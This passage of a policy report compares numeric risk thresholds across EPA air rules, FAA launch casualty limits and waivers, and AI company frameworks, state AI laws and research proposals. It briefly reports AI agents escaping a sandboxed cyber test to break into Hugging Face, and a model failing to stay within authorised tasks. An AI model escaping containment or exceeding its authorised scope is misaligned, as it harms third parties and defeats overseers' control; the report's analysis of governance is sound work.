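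In March 2025, EPA announced that it would reconsider both rules and invited companies to ask for presidential exemptions. The Clean Air Act allows the President to exempt a plant from a standard for up to two years at a time if he determines that the technology to meet it is unavailable and that the exemption is in the interest of national security. In July 2025, President Trump exempted dozens of named chemical plants and sterilisers, each for two years beyond its deadline. Environmental and community groups sued, arguing that the technology exists.

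Neither condition for an exemption concerns the risk to neighbours, so the President could grant exemptions without claiming that one in 10,000 was too strict or that EPA had miscalculated. A binding limit in the same section of the Act would not have prevented them, because the President's power covers any standard under that section.

### The four questions for both designs

| | Delaney clause | Benchmark for air pollutants |
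|---|---|---|
| Who could change it? | Congress | EPA chose it, and Congress has referred to it in the Act since 1990 |
| Did anyone change, avoid or drop it? | Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996, and FDA left Red No. 3 in food for 35 years after its cancer finding | The figures are unchanged, but the President postponed the deadlines of named plants in 2025 |
| Who sued, and with what result? | Consumer and environmental groups won in 1987 and 1992 | NRDC won in 1987, before the benchmark existed, and lost in 2008. Other groups challenged the 2025 exemptions |
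| Which decisions came out differently? | The bans on Orange No. 17, Red No. 19 and Red No. 3 | The benzene standards of 1989 and the chemical-plant and steriliser standards of 2024 |

The Delaney clause was easier to enforce in court than the benchmark. A plaintiff needed only the agency's own finding that a substance caused cancer, and no judge had to examine a risk calculation. Under the benchmark, NRDC had to show in 2008 that EPA's judgement was unreasonable, which is much harder.

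In the cases that reached a decision, the ban did less for public health than the benchmark, because FDA estimated that the risk from all three dyes was close to zero. The ban may have prevented more harm by discouraging companies from developing carcinogenic additives, but there is no record of products that were never developed. The benzene standards removed thousands of tons of a known human carcinogen from the air. EPA might have achieved much of this with technology standards alone, since its 1976 rule for vinyl chloride required a 95% cut without using any figure for acceptable risk. The 2024 standards are better evidence for the benchmark, because the chemical plants already had technology standards and EPA tightened them after the calculated risk had risen above one in 10,000.

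## The US public-risk limit for rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches from the United States and launches by American companies abroad. Under section 450.101 of its regulations, a company may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than one in 10,000. EPA uses the same figure for air pollutants, but with a different meaning and only as a presumption. The FAA's limit value binds the company directly, whereas the Dutch limit binds the authority that grants a permit. The FAA may waive its limit, and has waived it or its predecessors for several flights.

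### The figures

In August 2026, according to eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the government's online copy of the rule, the main limits were:

| Who or what is at risk | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties |
| Staff of neighbouring operations at the launch site, as a group | 2 in 10,000 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty |
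| Any one member of the neighbouring staff | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| An aircraft | 1 in a million chance of being hit by dangerous debris |

A casualty is a death or a serious injury. The limits for people cover the combined risk from debris, toxic gas and the blast wave from an explosion. The same limits apply separately to a reentry from orbit.

The figures apply to a single launch, so a person who lives near a busy site can face a much higher risk over a year. At 100 launches a year, each at the individual limit, the yearly risk would be about one in 10,000. HSE regards a yearly risk of death above that level as intolerable for the public, although the FAA's figure also counts serious injuries.

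### Calculating expected casualties

Expected casualties are the average number of people a flight would kill or seriously injure if the company could repeat it many times. In simplified form, analysts divide the flight into phases and multiply three numbers for each:

expected casualties = P(failure in that phase) × casualty area × people per square kilometre

The casualty area is the total area of ground on which the falling pieces would kill or seriously injure anyone present. With invented figures, a flight might look like this:

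| Phase | Probability of failure | Casualty area | People per km² | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing an inhabited coast | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 km² | 40 | 0.00008 |
| Crossing almost empty land | 1 in 100 | 0.002 km² | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Total | | | | 0.0001 |

This flight is exactly at the limit. If 4,000 people live on the coast, the average resident's risk is 0.00008 / 4,000, or one in 50 million, which is far below the individual limit. The collective limit is usually the harder one to meet, because 100 people who each face a risk of one in a million are enough to reach it.

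Expected casualties are an average over all possible outcomes, so the rule also limits the average harm if a particular failure occurs. In the example, a failure near the coast would cause 0.002 × 40 = 0.08 casualties on average. If this average exceeds 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable failure, the operator must be able to abort the flight, for instance by destroying the rocket, or must convince the FAA that the vehicle is reliable enough.

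The probability of failure is often the least certain input. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, but the methods used at two federal launch sites gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its next flight. In the example, doubling both failure probabilities would put the flight at twice the limit. For a new rocket with two successful flights and no failures, one standard method puts the chance of failure at 28%. The FAA lets operators choose their method if the data are accurate and the results are at least as cautious as past accidents suggest, whereas the Dutch government prescribes a single program.

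### Air Force practice and the first waivers

The FAA based its first limits on those the US Air Force imposed at its launch ranges. According to the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the Air Force had allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from each hazard. The total risk of a launch could therefore reach 90 in a million if debris, toxic gas and blast each reached its limit. If the mission included a reentry vehicle, the debris risk of launch and reentry together could not exceed 30 in a million.

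Companies whose flights exceeded a limit could ask for a waiver, which the law allows if it is in the public interest and does not jeopardise public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. None of these conditions is numeric, so the FAA has to judge how far above the limit a flight may go.

In December 2010 the FAA published a waiver of its mission risk limit for the reentry of SpaceX's Dragon capsule (*Waiver of Acceptable Mission Risk Restriction for Reentry and a Reentry Vehicle*, 2010). In 2013 it let SpaceX exceed the blast limit, as long as the collective risk stayed within 100 in a million. The largest of these exceptions was for the 2014 test flight of NASA's Orion capsule, which United Launch Alliance and Lockheed Martin carried out. The companies calculated a risk from debris of about 165 in a million, against a limit of 30, according to the FAA's *Amended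 Waiver for Launch and Mission Risk* (2014). The FAA accepted that figure, then authorised up to 218 in a million after the companies updated their analysis.

The FAA later admitted that it had wrongly counted the risk from parts that fall after the vehicle reaches orbit. It also said that its launch waivers had kept flights within the limit of 100 in a million used at federal ranges. The Orion figures, at least as the agency calculated them at the time, are inconsistent with that statement.

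### The 2016 rule

In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit, the Air Force raised its limit to 100 in a million for all three hazards combined. NASA adopted the same level that year. The FAA proposed it in 2014 and adopted it in July 2016, with separate limits for launch and reentry. The FAA wrote the limit with one significant digit, as 1 × 10⁻⁴, so a calculated risk of up to 149 in a million rounds down and passes.

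| Type of mission | Old limit, per million | New limit in practice, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Launch with risk only from debris | 30 | 149 |
| Launch with equal risk from all three hazards | 90 | 149 |
| Launch and reentry, debris only | 30 for both together | 149 for each |

The rule loosened the collective limit in all three cases, although adding toxic gas to the reentry calculation made that part stricter. The FAA argued that 90 and 149 were not substantively different because the inputs are too uncertain to support a second significant digit. ACTA, a launch-risk firm, replied that the difference between 100 and 149 was "real and significant" and that it put the limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice.

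The FAA was right that the risk estimates are uncertain, but that uncertainty does not justify rounding in the operator's favour. The new rule still depends on a second digit, since an estimate of 149 passes and one of 151 fails. The true risk may also be higher than the estimate. For the new rocket with two successful flights, the FAA calculated about a 20% chance that the real failure probability was at least twice the assumed one.

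The safety record could not settle the question either, because a record without casualties is the most likely result under both limits. At 30 in a million, 5,000 launches would cause 0.15 casualties on average, and at 100 in a million they would cause 0.5. The FAA said it was relying on the judgement of the Air Force and NASA, and on its statutory duty to regulate only as far as safety requires, not on the few flights made under waivers.

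The waivers also became a reason to raise the limit. The FAA estimated that, without the new rule, companies would seek 38 more of them by 2025, at a total cost of $8.3 million to $16.7 million to industry and government. Blue Origin wanted an even higher limit, 1,000 in a million, because federal ranges had granted waivers for government reentries up to that level. It argued that a limit stricter than actual practice leaves companies unsure what the real limit is. The FAA refused, saying that an ordinary limit should be stricter than what is acceptable in unusual circumstances.

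The individual limit, by contrast, became stricter for rockets that fly once. A company commenting on the proposal said that the FAA had never waived this limit for a launch, and the agency found too little evidence to relax it. For these rockets, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applied a limit of one in a million to each hazard separately. Part 450, which took effect in March 2021, applies it to the three hazards combined.

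### Starship SN8 and the waiver of 2024

On 9 December 2020 SpaceX launched SN8, a prototype of its Starship vehicle, from Boca Chica in Texas. The FAA disclosed in February 2021 that it had refused SpaceX's request for a waiver to exceed the maximum public risk, and that the company had launched anyway. The Verge, a technology news site that obtained correspondence about the flight, reported that the concern was that the weather could strengthen the blast wave from an explosion. An FAA inspector warned SpaceX shortly before liftoff that launching would breach its licence. The prototype exploded on landing, but nobody was hurt.

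The FAA required SpaceX to investigate the breach and its own safety culture, and stopped tests that could endanger the public until the agency had approved corrective measures. It did not fine the company. The next prototype, SN9, flew on 2 February 2021, eight weeks after SN8, and some of that time was ordinary preparation. The sanction was mild for knowingly exceeding a limit on public risk. In 2024 the FAA proposed fines of more than $600,000 against SpaceX for procedural breaches at other launches, such as using an unapproved control room.

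SpaceX later obtained a waiver for Starship by the normal route. Starship's test flights stopped just short of orbit, so the FAA treated each as a single suborbital flight with one limit of 100 in a million. An orbital mission would have had that limit separately for launch and for reentry. In April 2024 SpaceX asked for Starship to be treated the same way. The FAA could not decide before the fourth flight in June, so SpaceX moved its request to the fifth. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024), granted in July, doubled the limit to 200 in a million, with no more than 100 in a million for either phase.

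The FAA reasoned that the path SpaceX had chosen was safer than going into orbit, because debris would almost certainly land in the Indian Ocean. If Starship failed in orbit, it could fall almost anywhere, and the agency put that risk at 40 to 50 times the limit. The argument is sensible, but it exposes a gap in the limit. The launch figure covers an orbital flight only until it reaches orbit, and the reentry figure applies only from the last check before a deliberate return. The risk from a vehicle that fails in between and falls at random counts towards neither, as ACTA had complained before the 2016 rule. SpaceX therefore needed a waiver for a path that avoided a larger risk that neither figure counted.

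### The executive order of August 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14335 told the government to simplify launch licensing and increase the number of launches. The FAA responded in 2026 with three sets of proposals:

- In July it proposed to waive 13 statutes for launch licences, most of them environmental, as Holland & Knight's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) describes.
- In October it proposed five changes to Part 450, including a simpler analysis of blast effects and electronic filing of waiver requests (ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026) lists all five).
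- In November it proposed three more, on when an operator must abort a flight and on vehicles that fall from orbit at random. Comments were due by 9 December, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

None of these proposals would change the limits of one in 10,000 or one in a million, or the conditions for a waiver. Two would change how risk is calculated. One would have analysts of blast effects consider only places where people actually are, and no longer hypothetical ones. This can only lower the calculated risk or leave it the same, and it is reasonable if the data on where people are is good. The other would let operators account for a vehicle breaking up as it falls when they assess whether a random reentry could injure many people at once.

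The FAA plans a broader overhaul in 2027, so the figures may change. Even if they stay the same, the total risk can rise with the number of flights. The government wants 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, and the Department of Transportation expects 10,000 by 2035. If all 10,000 were at the collective limit, the expected number of casualties would be one a year. Most flights are probably well below the limit, but no provision tightens it as flights become more frequent. In 2016 the FAA promised only to review it periodically and to consider the number of launches, among other factors.

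### Changes, breaches and the absence of lawsuits

The FAA can change the limit by regulation after publishing a proposal and considering comments, as it did in 2016. It can also waive the limit for a particular company without changing the rule. Both procedures leave a public record.

No court appears to have ruled on the limit or on a waiver from it. SpaceX did not contest the refusal of its waiver request in 2020, and companies generally have more to gain from applying again than from suing the agency that licenses them. Environmental groups sued the FAA in 2023, but over its environmental review of Starship, and a federal judge ruled for the agency in 2025. The July 2026 proposal would remove the duty to carry out such reviews for launch licences, and so remove the ground on which those groups sued.

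The limit has affected individual flights unevenly. The FAA expected it to force operators to choose another landing site if a capsule would come down on land with a dangerous amount of toxic propellant. The limit also gave the agency grounds to refuse a waiver for the SN8 flight, but the refusal did not stop it and at most delayed the next flight.

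## AI thresholds in company policies and in law

Most thresholds for catastrophic AI risk are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do and give no probability of harm. A company may decide that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards, and test each new model for that ability. A risk threshold would cap the probability of a harm of a given severity, as the FAA's limit does for launches. Companies use capabilities as a stand-in for risk because there is no accepted method for calculating the probability that a model contributes to a catastrophe. The NRC used core damage as a stand-in for deaths, but its staff could check that measure against the agency's health objectives.

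Companies wrote these thresholds first, and legislators followed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation for AI governance, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The resulting rules differ in who controls the threshold and what follows a breach:

| Threshold | Who sets it | Who may change it, and with what notice | Penalty for a breach |
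|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | The company | The company. Anthropic publishes a change no later than the day it takes effect | None under the framework itself |
| EU AI Act: training with more than 10²⁵ operations | The EU legislature | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
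| EU Code of Practice: criteria for acceptable risk | The company that signs | The company, which sends the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days | None under the Code, but the Act's fines if the company also breaches the Act |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | The developer, which publishes a material change and its reasons within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
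| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer | The developer, which must publish the change | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

### What the companies promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

- a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
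- a model can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse;
- people rely so heavily on AI systems, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe;
- AI systems can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

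Only the threshold for automated research comes with figures. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two normal years of progress in one:

1. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together this is a ninefold increase.
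2. Two normal years give 9 × 9, or an 81-fold increase.
3. Progress has doubled if the 81-fold increase takes one year.

The rate has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly growth to threefold, but AI researchers kept it at ninefold. Ninefold growth is two threefold increases, so progress would be twice as fast as without AI. It would be no faster than before, though, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026, reasoning that such a trend would probably continue and not accelerate. That reasoning is sound for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but it means AI could account for half of all progress without triggering the safeguards.

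Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company. Staff can report breaches, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At "Critical", it must also do so during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The framework lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

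Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews its safety arguments before a general release. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company would stop developing a model that reached the critical level and would not release one at the high level. Both frameworks define their thresholds in words, as abilities or outcomes.

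xAI's August 2025 risk management framework required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, an honesty test. These limits are easy to check, but they are a poor measure of harm. If a model answers 4.9% of restricted queries at random, somebody who rephrases a question 20 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The true chance depends on how independent the attempts are, which the limit does not measure.

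### The European presumption and the criteria behind it

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception, so the number is a presumptive benchmark. It determines only whether extra duties apply, such as testing the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act contains no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

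Like the Dutch contour, the threshold depends on a calculation that can stop reflecting the hazard. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same abilities with 6 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 1.2 × 10²⁵, the model falls below the threshold but is just as dangerous. The Commission can respond by changing the threshold or by designating a model that is below it.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills part of the gap. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must define measurable tiers of systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must not go ahead with development or release until they have reduced any unacceptable risk. Each company is therefore bound by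 limits it set itself. The Commission could not impose the fines in the table until August 2026.

### State laws that hold a developer to its own text

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest requirements fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. HSE's criterion for a major industrial site in Britain also starts at 50 deaths but, unlike SB 53, specifies a frequency, which is one in 5,000 a year.

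A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It must then follow the framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. An invented example shows how far this binds:

| What the developer wrote | What it did | Result |
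|---|---|---|
| No release without safeguard Y if a model scores above 50% on a test | Released a model that scored 60%, without Y | A clear breach |
| The same | Raised the figure to 70%, released the model and published its reasons within 30 days | Probably no breach |
| No release until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Released the model with some safeguards | A breach only if the attorney general can show that they were not sufficient |

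A developer that writes a precise number therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes a vague phrase. The NRC's new reactor rule also lets the applicant choose its own measure of risk, but the agency must approve that measure before it grants a licence, whereas SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve the framework. The SB 53 penalty is also small beside the European one, which at 3% of yearly revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

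The RAISE Act, as both houses of the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Like the British duty, the prohibition set no numeric limit, and a court could have applied it to the release itself. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this provision, the Act's strictest, before the law took effect and brought the Act close to California's law.

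These laws do not necessarily enforce Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy uses the company's own broad definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic deals with SB 53's statutory definition in "separate compliance frameworks". To enforce a promise made only in the policy, the attorney general would first have to show that the promise is part of the framework the law requires, or that the company misled the public about it.

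### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company loosened some supporting rules well before it gave up this pledge, and logged the changes publicly:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of every three | A short interval led to rushed tests of lower quality |
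| October 2024 | The ability of a model to copy itself and survive on its own now prompts further tests, not stronger safeguards | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not need them |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next level in advance | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security need not withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small |

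Anthropic changed the interval after a breach. In its record of past versions, Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed a round of evaluations three days late. It also admits that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one set was not designed to establish the safety buffer in the policy. The three-day delay probably did no harm, and the company volunteered the information. But it responded to a missed deadline by doubling the interval, much as the FAA cited its own waivers as a reason to raise the launch limit. The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first applied the security standard in question to a model.

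Anthropic has also made its policy stricter in some ways. It added thresholds in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, saying that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and to be more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic therefore removed the pledge when it was close to constraining the company, though the timing does not prove that the approaching threshold caused the rewrite.

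Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on all developers. If one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Suppose each of four developers adds a one-percentage-point chance of catastrophe. If one pauses and the others do not change, the total falls from about four points to three. Pausing would raise the total only if the others each rose above about 1.33 points, because they raced harder or took over its customers. The argument therefore depends on how competitors would react, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen". A Dutch chemical plant cannot make this argument, because the limit applies to each site regardless of what neighbouring plants do.

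The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. A promise to delay survives in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
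- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will then delay until it matches their precautions.

"Highly capable" means a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Neither promise covers a model that crosses only the weapons or sabotage thresholds, although the company commits to maintaining its existing protections for weapons. Both promises also stop applying when two companies are level and one has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any case, and the policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

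In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, one commenter objected to Anthropic's move from an unconditional to a conditional policy, calling it "massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on others, it could have written that. The commenter also distinguished the old policy's clarity about when Anthropic would pause from Anthropic's ability to change the policy. In both respects the pledge resembled a guidance value. It was clear, but outsiders knew what to expect only as long as Anthropic kept it.

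### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, its agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for another model, GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development.

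The April 2025 framework set two relevant requirements. Safeguards had to minimise the risks sufficiently during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. What the company did was less than a full halt:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls |
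| 18 August | It announces a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It starts the largest run |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical, the first model at that level |
| 3 September | It begins to release Astra to selected organisations |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) tied the measures of 18 August to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra, so the pause cannot be credited to the threshold alone. OpenAI could also argue that its duty to halt began only when a model reached the level, not while that was merely a possibility, which would mean it acted early. But the pause had ended by the time OpenAI made the designation, and it released the model two days later.

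OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the finding behind the designation, which is that Astra, with the right tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI acknowledges in the post that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. It was up to OpenAI, advised by a group of its own leaders, to decide whether the safeguards were strong enough.

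The company was meanwhile revising the rule it was applying. On 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI reported its first possible Critical model, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered "initial guidelines" for structured safety arguments and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. Outsiders therefore had no finished standard for judging the release. They also had conflicting accounts of whether the team that assessed catastrophic risks still existed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relates that the Financial Times reported the team's disbanding in July, and that OpenAI disputes this.

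Astra is the clearest case of a capability threshold delaying a release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release after the August finding and restricted the strongest cyber functions. Some safeguards could also block ordinary users' legitimate tasks by mistake. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning, but it would have needed some of that time anyway.

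OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the model as an example of holding back a release that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. Such a fault in behaviour can matter even if the model has not crossed a capability threshold.

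InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, describes a proposal that OpenAI's leaders had made by the end of November for shared standards to cap how far AI may exceed human abilities. The cap could be raised later, and they left open who would enforce the standards. They proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Dutch officials also had difficulty comparing rival risk programs before they made one of them mandatory.

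### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleged that the company's failure to secure and monitor its tests created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

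Both claims rest on general duties that predate SB 53 and contain no threshold. A breach of SB 53 could support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers business practices that other statutes prohibit, but the state does not need to prove such a breach. It can argue that the tests were dangerous whatever OpenAI had written in its framework.

OpenAI's promises still matter to the case. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's assurances about safety and security deceptive. A voluntary policy can thus gain some legal force, because a company that tells the public it follows a rule may face legal claims if it doesn't. Similarly, the Dutch Council of State held the minister to his own earthquake norm. The risk of such claims also gives companies a reason to promise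 less.

The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up the profits from them. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The penalties would total $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million customers who had read a deceptive promise. A court order could constrain the company more than either sum, and could set safeguards that OpenAI could not revise by itself. The court had not ruled on any of this by early December.

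### Whether Washington will override the states

Federal pre-emption, the displacement of state law by national law, could remove the only American statutes that give these thresholds any force. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override certain state laws. Neither measure is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither can cancel a state law.

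Political pressure worked faster than litigation. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, much as SB 53 does. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a state House committee approved the bill without dissent, but the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

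The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democratic representative introduced in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bill covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A duty to publish and follow a framework falls under risk transparency. The word "new" might have spared laws already in force, but states could hardly have tightened them.

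Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill so that it would displace only less stringent state laws, and might proceed without her Republican co-author. That test would be awkward to apply to SB 53, because the law's protection depends on what each developer writes in its framework. At a panel on 1 December, a trade association, a privacy group and a Utah legislator still disagreed over how far a national law should override state laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive national law.

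## Proposals for a numeric limit on catastrophic AI risk

No government appears to have set or formally proposed a maximum probability for an AI catastrophe. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, but each could choose its own. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD later gathered experts from AI companies and from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss the question. According to the OECD's post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some objected that AI systems are new, change constantly and serve many purposes, and that there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The experts did not settle on a figure.

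Governments have not settled on a numeric limit for catastrophic AI risk, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has decided on an acceptable failure rate even for high-risk uses such as medical triage. The proposed numbers therefore come from researchers, who disagree about who should set a limit and what should happen when a model exceeds it.

### Who would set the number, and with what force

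Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company might decide how much extra risk of a large cyberattack it could accept, work out which capabilities would raise the risk that far, and then test its models for them. The risk threshold would inform release decisions without determining them, which makes it a guidance value. The three researchers consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set it.

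*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) would give a numeric limit more force. Regulators would set a maximum risk through a democratic process, and until they do, companies would set and document their own. One sample limit is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. At that level, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would be about 65%, so the sample is more useful for showing how to state a limit than for deciding how high to set it.

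Under this framework, a developer treats the limit as a budget, divides it among types of risk, and then pairs each warning sign with a safeguard. In a hypothetical example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must reach a certain security level to keep the yearly chance of damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. A developer that cannot provide the safeguard must stop development until it can. *CENTRY* (2026) applies the budget idea within a single AI system by limiting the risk each component may contribute.

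*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes the option closest to a limit value. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the model, and regulators would compare the result with a preset tolerance before certifying a system for release. The tolerance would apply to a permit decision, as the Dutch limit does. Touzet and colleagues leave its level to policymakers. They also found that all five industries they examined combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain events. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees because nobody fully understands how their models work internally.

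These proposals do not describe current practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 7% on setting a risk tolerance and recommended stating a maximum in terms of probability and severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that thresholds worded with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

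### Borrowing a figure from other industries

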